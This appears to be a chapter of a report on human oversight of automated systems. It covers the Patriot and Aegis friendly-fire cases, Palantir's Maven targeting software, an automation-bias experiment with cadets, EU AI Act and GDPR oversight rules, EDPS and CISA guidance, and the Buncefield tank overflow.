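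### How Patriot mistook a Tornado for a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, explains how this happened.

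Patriot's software compared each track's flight profile and other characteristics with programmed criteria. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. One criterion was the lack of a reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a system that sends a coded signal to an aircraft and checks the reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

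The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply, and they fired. The missing reply did not independently confirm the symbol, because the software had already counted it as evidence of a missile.

Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry says they had about one minute to decide, which left little time to relay a question and get an answer. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than 10 seconds.

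If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could not have known this, and a real missile would have kept coming. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, and that nobody faced discipline.

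### Three units that agreed on the wrong answer

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Under this arrangement, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

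The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of the investigation. One battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reached the same conclusion and decided that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident" that the others were right. But their agreement was weak evidence, because all three units used the same type of system and the command centre had heard from the first battery before making its own judgement.

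According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes instead that the officer in charge there said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare, and that he either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. If Hawley is right, the arrangement meant to give people a second look depended on their remembering a setting during an apparent attack.

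Hawley also attributes the missile track to radar interference. In his account there was no missile, and the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for one. The summary does not explain why the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley had studied the investigators' reports, many of them classified, but he published this version 14 years later in what he calls a mostly personal story.

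### What the reviews said about trusting the software

The RAF inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The crews had practised recognising general types of threat, but not false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, also concluded that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It considered Patriot's largely automatic operation suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

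As with Horizon, overall accuracy was a poor guide to the cases that mattered. If each sortie gave Patriot one chance to mistake an aircraft for a missile, two errors in 41,000 sorties would make it 99.995% accurate. But US Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, so those two errors made up 18% of their engagements.

Hawley writes in his 2007 report that a series of tests had already revealed misclassifications by Patriot, but that this information never reached operators' training. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its users believed that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the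 skills officers needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

Hawley attributes the crews' mistakes to automation bias. It is doubtful that the Tornado case meets Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, which requires contrary evidence that the operator could have used. The crew had little evidence against the symbol, and their doctrine was to believe it. A working link to headquarters or narrower criteria would have helped them more than a warning about automation bias.

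After the second accident, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this impractical against ballistic missiles, which leave too little time to ask permission, but Iraq launched no more of them. The Army later taught trainees that the system could be wrong and how to query its classifications. By 2017 the Army had not made training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley accepts automatic firing in some cases, because a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot.

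### The Navy's Aegis

If misplaced trust was the problem, training operators to doubt the software might prevent it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, the air-defence system on US Navy ships. Their automatic functions are very similar. Each can identify tracks, recommend targets, and fire without further human action, though an operator can still stop it. But the Army used Patriot differently from the way the Navy used Aegis.

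| | Patriot in the Army, up to 2003 | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | Usually left to the software | Several sailors take part, and can do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Firing | Automatic by default | Preference for decisions by people |
| Training | Drills and trust in the system | Operators' own responsibility, and the possibility that equipment such as IFF is faulty |
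| Best-known accidents | Crews accepted wrong classifications | A crew failed to use correct data |

In 1988, the USS Vincennes, which used the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

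Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) treats this as a case of algorithm aversion and says that the crew rejected the system's output. The 2024 comparison says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The two explanations call for different remedies, because more trust in Aegis would not have helped a sailor who had misread the altitude.

A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF may malfunction and tells crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that doesn't reply. The pilot provides an independent visual check, which the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. But if time is short, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." So under enough time pressure, the Navy's cautious procedure led to the same decision as the Army's. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes accident, so it is weak evidence of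 how the ship's crew had trained.

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. The strike group had spent hours fighting off drones and missiles. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation concluded the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, a legal officer elsewhere in the group noticed friendly markings on a contact that had been treated as an incoming missile, but this did not stop the firing in time.

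These accidents do not show which service's approach is safer. Comparing the approaches would require knowing how many correct decisions each produced and accounting for the different threats the Army and Navy faced.

### What the Maven Smart System proposes and who approves it

Patriot and Aegis identify objects that may be about to strike. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military, helps staff find and choose targets and plan attacks on them. It merges satellite and drone images with other intelligence, then recommends targets. It can also suggest how much force to use, based on the people, aircraft and weapons available, according to a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline.

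In February 2026 the Pentagon said it would phase out Claude, an Anthropic AI model that helps power Maven, after Anthropic refused to allow its use in autonomous weapons and surveillance. Palantir says other models can replace it. A new model may make different mistakes, so what operators have learned about Claude's weak points may no longer apply. According to a Reuters report cited by the BBC, the Pentagon has also made Maven an official programme of record, which commits it to long-term use across the armed forces.

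Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, told the BBC that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision." He added that this was the "current set-up", and that each military decides who may approve what.

*Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes the human step in more detail, based on conversations with Palantir in May 2026. Parts of the platform behind Maven can be automated so that an operator approves a target and the software passes it to a weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets and sent them on from a phone or tablet. In another example, the platform sent a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. These are the supplier's accounts of what the platform can do, so they do not show how American forces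 approved targets in Iran.

Mosley's statement could be true of both an analyst who spent a day examining a building and a pilot who received its coordinates a minute earlier. Both can refuse, so both have what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but only the analyst is likely to know enough to have a reason to refuse.

An operator cannot use one source to check another if they address different questions, even if the sources share no data. In a hypothetical example, an old intelligence report says that an armed group uses a warehouse. Maven displays the report beside a new satellite image, and the two match on the building's location and shape, but the image may not show who uses the warehouse now. The operator needs to know the report's date and needs a recent source on who uses the building, such as an observer who has watched people come and go.

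### What is known about its use in Iran

The United States began its attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026 and had launched more than 11,000 strikes by the time of the BBC interview. Accounts differ in how strongly they link Maven to these strikes.

| Kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Official statement | Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI systems help officers sift large amounts of data in seconds |
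| Supplier's statement | Palantir said that Maven had been "instrumental" to the US management of the war |
| Press reports | Maven identified many of the targets, and took information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days |
| Left open by these accounts | Which targets Maven proposed, how long staff spent on each, and how many they rejected |

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a school in the town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed 168 people, including around 110 children. Pentagon officials later faced questions about whether tools such as Maven had identified targets in that strike. Neither those questions nor the reports of Maven's general use establish that the software proposed the school. Even if it did, the mistake could have been in the data, the software's inference or the human review.

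### Time to verify a target

Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that the emphasis on speed and scale "leaves very little time for meaningful verification of targets". Mosley denied that Maven rushes decisions and called the faster pace a "consequence of the increased efficiency".

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that an American unit of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. If those 20 people each spent 12 hours a day checking proposed targets, they would have 240 working hours between them. That allows three hours per target if there are 80 targets a day, but only about 14 minutes if there are 1,000. Software that finds targets faster therefore reduces the time available for each check unless commanders add staff or limit the number of targets.

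A Patriot crew must decide before an incoming missile arrives. Commanders planning an attack on a fixed building can often postpone it until somebody has checked the target. With other targets, delay may let a moving one escape or leave their own troops under threat. For many of Maven's targets, the organisation therefore partly sets the time limit, and the operator may have no power to change it.

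The number of wrong targets that get through depends on how much evidence commanders require, as well as how much time operators have to review each target. Early reports about Lavender, a system that Israel used to search for suspected combatants in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. *What is Human in Judgment?* says that this is probably incorrect and that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If commanders accept weaker evidence, more wrong targets will reach the operators, and some may pass even a slow review because they meet the official standard.

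### West Point cadets and aircraft identification

*What is Human in Judgment?* mainly reports an experiment on whether military training protects people from wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in an online exercise. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022, were 25 or younger, and had attended university.

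Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they answered, then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly labelled the adviser an AI or a human analyst, described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and made its advice right or wrong.

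The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. They then estimated how often participants switched to an AI's wrong answer, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

| Share of rounds in which participants changed their answer | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| To follow wrong advice from an AI (easier rounds, adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
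| After any advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| After any advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| After any advice from an "extensively tested" adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| After any advice from an adviser "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Labelling the adviser an AI instead of a human made no significant difference in either group, but this comparison combines right and wrong advice. The results for wrong advice cover only the AI, so they don't show whether people would have been less likely to follow the same wrong advice from a human. The last four rows are more useful for comparing conditions than as absolute rates, since overall switching was 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in the paper's summary statistics.

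The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The researchers interpret this as well-judged trust, which would be sensible outside the laboratory, where tested systems usually perform better. In the experiment, however, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, because the researchers had assigned the two separately. A commander who tells staff that a system has passed its tests may therefore make them more likely to accept its mistakes, as the advertised 96% accuracy may have done in the heart-sound study.

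The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include people who kept an answer that already matched the advice. The cadets' 229 "rejections" come from 516 rounds, about half of which should have included correct advice. If all 229 had been real disagreements, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of the rounds with correct advice, although they got 77% right in practice.

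The comparison cannot prove that military training made the difference. Cadets were more often male, knew more about AI, and scored 77% during practice, compared with 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but not for every other difference between West Point cadets and students in other countries. The two groups also took part three years apart, and AI tools became far more common in that time. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the exercise.

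The Patriot crews had military training too, which the reviews blamed for teaching them to trust the system. What people learn about a particular machine may matter more than whether they are soldiers. The cadets could also check a picture against their adviser, which was wrong about half the time, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had only a symbol from a system that was nearly always right.

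## What law and official guidance require of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what the operator of a high-risk system must be able to do. The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include software for hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI built into regulated products. The Act does not cover military systems such as Patriot and Maven. It calls the firm that supplies a system the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

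### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies them for the deployer to put in place.

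Paragraph 4 lists five things that operators must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the operator must be able to do | A case where this was difficult |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | FirstEnergy's operators did not know their alarms had stopped |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | The Army trained Patriot crews to trust the system |
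| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Staff at San Pedro Bay could not tell how accurate "Mile 0" was |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Robodebt's compliance officers had to send people to a website |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state | FirstEnergy's operators feared that a full restart would blind them |

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, clauses (a) and (c) concern knowledge, and (d) and (e) concern the power to act. None of the five mentions a second source of evidence or the time to consult one. An operator could have a good manual and a stop button but only the system's own data to judge it by. A regulator might decide that "appropriate" oversight of a risky system includes an independent check, but a provider could read the word as permission to leave one out.

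Clause 4(b) names automation bias and requires the provider to help operators stay aware of it. This is a weak remedy if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty is also hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the manual contains a warning much more easily than whether a caseworker with forty files waiting still has it in mind.

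Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. Separate confirmation matters because the Patriot units near Karbala grew more confident as they heard one another's reports. Two people who work apart can still make the same error if both see only the same blurred photograph.

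The Act would have covered few of the cases in the table, most of which happened outside the EU. Its recitals also exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. That would probably exclude Horizon's bookkeeping and Robodebt's averaging formula, although both caused great harm through simple arithmetic.

### What the provider and the deployer must supply

Operators depend on two organisations for these abilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures and, where applicable, explain how to interpret the output. They must also state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could change that accuracy. These circumstances matter as much as the accuracy figure. In the heart-sound study, participants knew that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they could not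 tell from this figure under which conditions it would fail.

The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*, here as it read in May 2026, before the latest amendments. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and must support them. It must also:

- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
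- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell people when a system listed in Annex III, such as one for hiring, helps to make a decision about them.

The condition on logs would limit this duty in an arrangement like Horizon's, where Fujitsu held the detailed archive. Overseers with formal authority also need the information to use it properly. HMRC's temporary staff had authority to suspend payments, but HMRC had moved the payroll check that would have shown when a payment should continue.

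A provider can pass on only the information it has. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a hypothetical system for ranking job applicants, which uses another company's general-purpose AI model to read CVs and score candidates. The firm that assembles the system is legally responsible for it, but may be unable to obtain the technical information it needs to show compliance. If the recruiter reviewing the shortlist sees a strange score, anyone who could explain it is then two companies away.

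### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union nine days earlier, amended the Act. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some systems already on the market will have a further grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

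Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. This is a fair reason, since Article 14 does not specify how much understanding or monitoring is enough. But the delay also means that deployers of these systems have no duty under the Act to give operators the abilities Article 14 lists for at least another 16 months.

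### When a credit score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies and covers automated decisions about people whether or not they involve AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

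In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", which seems to let organisations avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving such a score, and SCHUFA maintained that the bank had made the decision.

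The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. On SCHUFA's view, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

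The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". A lender's record of overrides is useful evidence, but it cannot show whether staff read the files before following the score.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the Court ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the credit agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

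Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Anyone adversely and significantly affected by a high-risk system's output may ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The law firm Steptoe notes that this right does not cover safety components in critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the new right will remain secondary to the one in the GDPR.

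### Whether the explanation also helps the operator

These explanations go to the person affected, usually on request and after the decision. The clerk who handled the application may never see them. But an organisation that must explain its decisions has to obtain the information first, and could show it to its own staff. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer body BEUC, makes the related point that deployers of opaque systems risk operating without adequate scrutiny.

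In a hypothetical case, a clerk sees that an applicant scored 40 where the pass mark is 60, with an explanation that she would have scored 65 without a missed payment in March. The clerk now knows which record to question, but not whether it is right. The applicant may have a bank statement showing that she paid, which would be an independent check, and she can see from the explanation that it is worth sending. The clerk and the applicant can find the error more easily together than either could alone.

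This works only if the clerk can reopen the case and the correction reaches the agency's records. It works best for a factual error in a single record. If the model gives missed payments too much weight, the explanation will accurately describe a bad rule, and a bank statement won't show that the rule is wrong.

### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its September 2025 staff paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, covers systems with or without AI and rejects twelve common assumptions. It offers no legal interpretation.

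| Assumption | The EDPS's reason or example |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | Road markings may be missing or damaged |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may have no mechanism for doing so |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham frequently followed a reoffending score |
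| Operators have authority to decide | An advisory group could not change how a British exam-grading algorithm was used |
| People and machines work better together | The pair may combine human slowness with machine inflexibility |
| Operators have the means to override | Polish job advisers lacked time, training and clear guidance |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice misled clinicians |
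| Oversight makes up for a defective system | Many doctors could not confidently challenge IBM's cancer-treatment software |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in a domestic-violence score |
| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver in a fatal Uber crash was watching a television show |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Robodebt's targets rewarded the number of debt notices |

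The examples show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. The Polish example is especially relevant to Article 14(d). From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. A legal right to override the software would not have helped those advisers unless someone also stopped their managers from interfering.

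The EDPS recommends explainable systems, and prefers models simple enough for people to follow directly when the stakes are high. But in an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with brief, easily understood explanations significantly reduced the accuracy of their choices. This finding is compatible with the EDPS's advice, since an operator who can follow a model's reasoning still needs to know when a case is beyond what the model can reliably handle.

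The Robodebt example is weaker. The EDPS describes employees who were responsible for reviewing debt notices but processed them without proper review. The Royal Commission, however, described a system that often raised debts with no officer involved, which points to a lack of power more than bad intentions.

### What the EDPS proposes

Many of the EDPS's proposals are for employers, who should give operators stable jobs, enough time for each review, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. Staff should be able to override the system without fearing the consequences. The EDPS also argues that workplace culture matters, citing a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

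The EDPS also wants regular external audits of how operators use a system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure, too, does not show how officers reached their decisions.

When staff cannot review every decision, they can review a sample. Suppose a fault affects 1% of 10,000 decisions and staff carefully check 500 chosen at random. They should find about five errors, and the chance of finding none is under 1%. Sampling is a good way to detect a fault, but each of the 100 people affected has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. The EDPS also points out that the harm may already have happened by the time of the review.

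For critical decisions, the paper suggests a second reviewer, who can check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case without seeing that decision. It also suggests using test cases to keep operators alert, such as fictional weapons inserted into airport X-ray images. The next section discusses how well such measures work.

### Guidance for industrial plant

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on adding AI to operational technology, the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes, including the SCADA systems of pipelines and power grids. CISA, an American agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart, and nine security agencies from seven countries published it in December 2025. The guidance focuses on machine learning and language models, but companies may also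 apply it to older kinds of automation.

Under the guidance, people remain ultimately responsible for safety. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and companies should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. If AI only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the same approval process as any other change. If it changes control settings itself, a problem may grow before operators notice. Companies should therefore define when a person must step in, for example when a reading passes a safety threshold or another sensor disagrees.

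The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may forget how to run the plant by hand. They recommend training staff to test AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings or their own senses. This is more specific than anything in Article 14, because the agencies advise companies to provide an independent check and teach people to use it.

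The guidance also claims that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training. Bainbridge's work gives reason to doubt this if involvement means watching a screen and approving suggestions, because an operator who only approves valve settings does not practise choosing them.

The agencies advise companies to ask for clear documentation of how the AI reaches its outputs, and to explore models that people can understand. But they consider it an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for industrial plant. They also want operators to know how often the system raises false alarms compared with true ones.

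Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control. The company should decide how poor the AI's performance must be to trigger that change, and its emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Contracts should let the company switch off AI features and require the supplier to report signs that its product can give improper advice. Under a similar duty, subpostmasters might have been told about Horizon's known bugs.

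Enbridge's ten-minute limit was also a fixed trigger, and the control room worked around it. Voluntary guidance gives regulators no way to detect such workarounds before an accident.

### Blame and the protection of faulty systems

Rules on oversight may do harm if they make a bad system look safe. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. He argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security. They also legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Suppliers and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

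In what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as the EDPS quotes her. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Subpostmasters closely fit her description because they paid for false shortfalls reported by Horizon, and an English court would presume that the computer was working.

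Operators are not always blamed. Central Command disciplined nobody for the Tornado's destruction, and the NTSB blamed Enbridge's organisation for much of what happened at Marshall. Operators can also be at fault. The Uber driver could have watched the road, although investigators also criticised the company for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Sterz and colleagues' conditions can help distinguish these cases because they tie responsibility to what the operator could know and do.

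Green's first claim is also too strong if it means that operators never catch errors. The call workers in Allegheny County compensated for many scores that were too low. They had the family's records and experience of the job, which suggests that whether operators catch errors depends on what an organisation gives them. This objection doesn't apply to his second claim, because an agency can advertise human oversight without providing such records or experience.

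Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends less on one person's dealings with a machine than on relationships among colleagues, with developers and with the people affected. A professional who gets a confident answer from AI may stop asking a colleague for advice. The Marshall control room supports part of her argument, since the analyst and the operator each left the judgement about a leak to the other. But Banks offers a theory and does not measure whether closer relationships reduce errors. Colleagues can also reinforce a mistake, as the Patriot units did.

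Green proposes reviewing the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve it. The EDPS similarly calls for public evaluation and approval before deployment, and says that systems that violate fundamental rights should be banned rather than left for operators to correct. The EDPS also presents Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into oversight through written justifications, rotating reviewers, collective decisions, narrow mandates, transparency and a right to go to court. Laux acknowledges that this would not remove all risk.

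Such a review could have stopped Robodebt, whose central error was visible in the formula. But the proposal to Cabinet concealed the use of averaging, so reviewers would have needed the power to examine the method. Approval must also lapse when the process changes, as HMRC's process did when it moved its payroll check after the pilot.

Institutional review cannot replace the operator's work on individual cases. Reviewers could have approved the design of the Allegheny tool and still missed the database queries that returned zeros, while the person taking the call could open the family's file.

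## Design changes that let operators check and overrule

An accident at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, shows where changes to equipment, screens and working rules might have helped operators catch an error. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 was filling with petrol from a pipeline. The tank's level gauge stuck at 03:05 the next morning, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major industrial hazards. The screen went on showing the same level while petrol kept flowing in. The tank's three high-level alarms all relied on the stuck gauge, so none sounded. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. The vapour exploded just after 06:00, injuring more than 40 people.

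### Safety instruments separate from the control system

Tank 912 also had an independent high-level switch. If the petrol rose above the three alarm levels, the switch was meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound its own alarm, whatever the gauge showed. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises companies to keep protective systems sufficiently independent of the control system, for example by giving them separate sensors, wiring and logic. Part of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on safety systems in the process industries, deals with preventing one cause from disabling several protections.

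A separate instrument gives operators back the second reading they lose when a company merges its data. If the instrument acts automatically, it also works when the operator has not noticed a problem. HSE assumes that operators typically fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in 100 at best.

Suppose an operator with an alarm fails one time in ten and an automatic switch fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, both will fail once in 1,000 emergencies. If a shared fault also disables both once in 200 emergencies, the combined rate rises to about six in 1,000. Improving the switch would do little to lower that rate while the shared fault remained.

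At Buncefield, both the gauge and the switch failed. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, and left it off. The same contractor maintained the gauge, which had stuck 14 times in just over three months without anyone finding the cause. Although the gauge and the switch shared no sensor, both were poorly maintained. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* records a recommendation made after the accident that a high-integrity system should prevent tanks from overflowing.

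The company has to pay for the extra equipment, regular tests and some unnecessary shutdowns. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, notes that older safety systems typically had no connection to the control system, but integrated ones are increasingly common. Suppliers try to keep the two systems independent by using separate processors and different software, so a buyer has to ask which parts they still share.

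### Displays that show physical relationships

A high-level switch reacts only when the tank is nearly full, so it could not have alerted the supervisors to the stuck gauge. A display can reveal such a fault much earlier if it compares readings that ought to agree. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) point out in *Ecological Interface Design* that a working plant obeys constraints, some set by physical laws and others by how engineers built it. A fault breaks at least one of these constraints. An ecological display shows them, so the operator can see when one no longer holds.

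Vicente and Rasmussen designed the method for events nobody foresaw. An ordinary alarm covers a danger that an engineer has anticipated, such as a level above a set limit. Comparing flow in with flow out can reveal a stuck gauge, a leak or an open valve, even if no engineer has written an alarm for it.

To decide what to display, designers describe the plant at several levels. For a petrol tank, the levels might be:

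| Level | Description of the tank |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Store petrol without spilling it |
| Flows of material and energy | Petrol in, minus petrol out, equals the increase in contents |
| Functions | Filling, storing and emptying |
| Equipment | Pumps, valves, gauge and flow meters |
| Physical form | The appearance and position of each item |

An operator who sees that the flows do not balance can move down the table to look for the faulty equipment, or up to judge how serious the fault is.

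Several experiments support these displays. *Integrated System Design* lists controlled studies with favourable results in process control, neonatal intensive care, aviation and other fields. *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision* cites work by Anokhin and colleagues in which an ecological display for a nuclear plant reduced errors, reaction time and workload. Reising and Sanderson, whose studies are on the first list, found that people diagnosed faults best when they had an ecological display and the plant had ample instruments, since a display can compare only flows that are measured.

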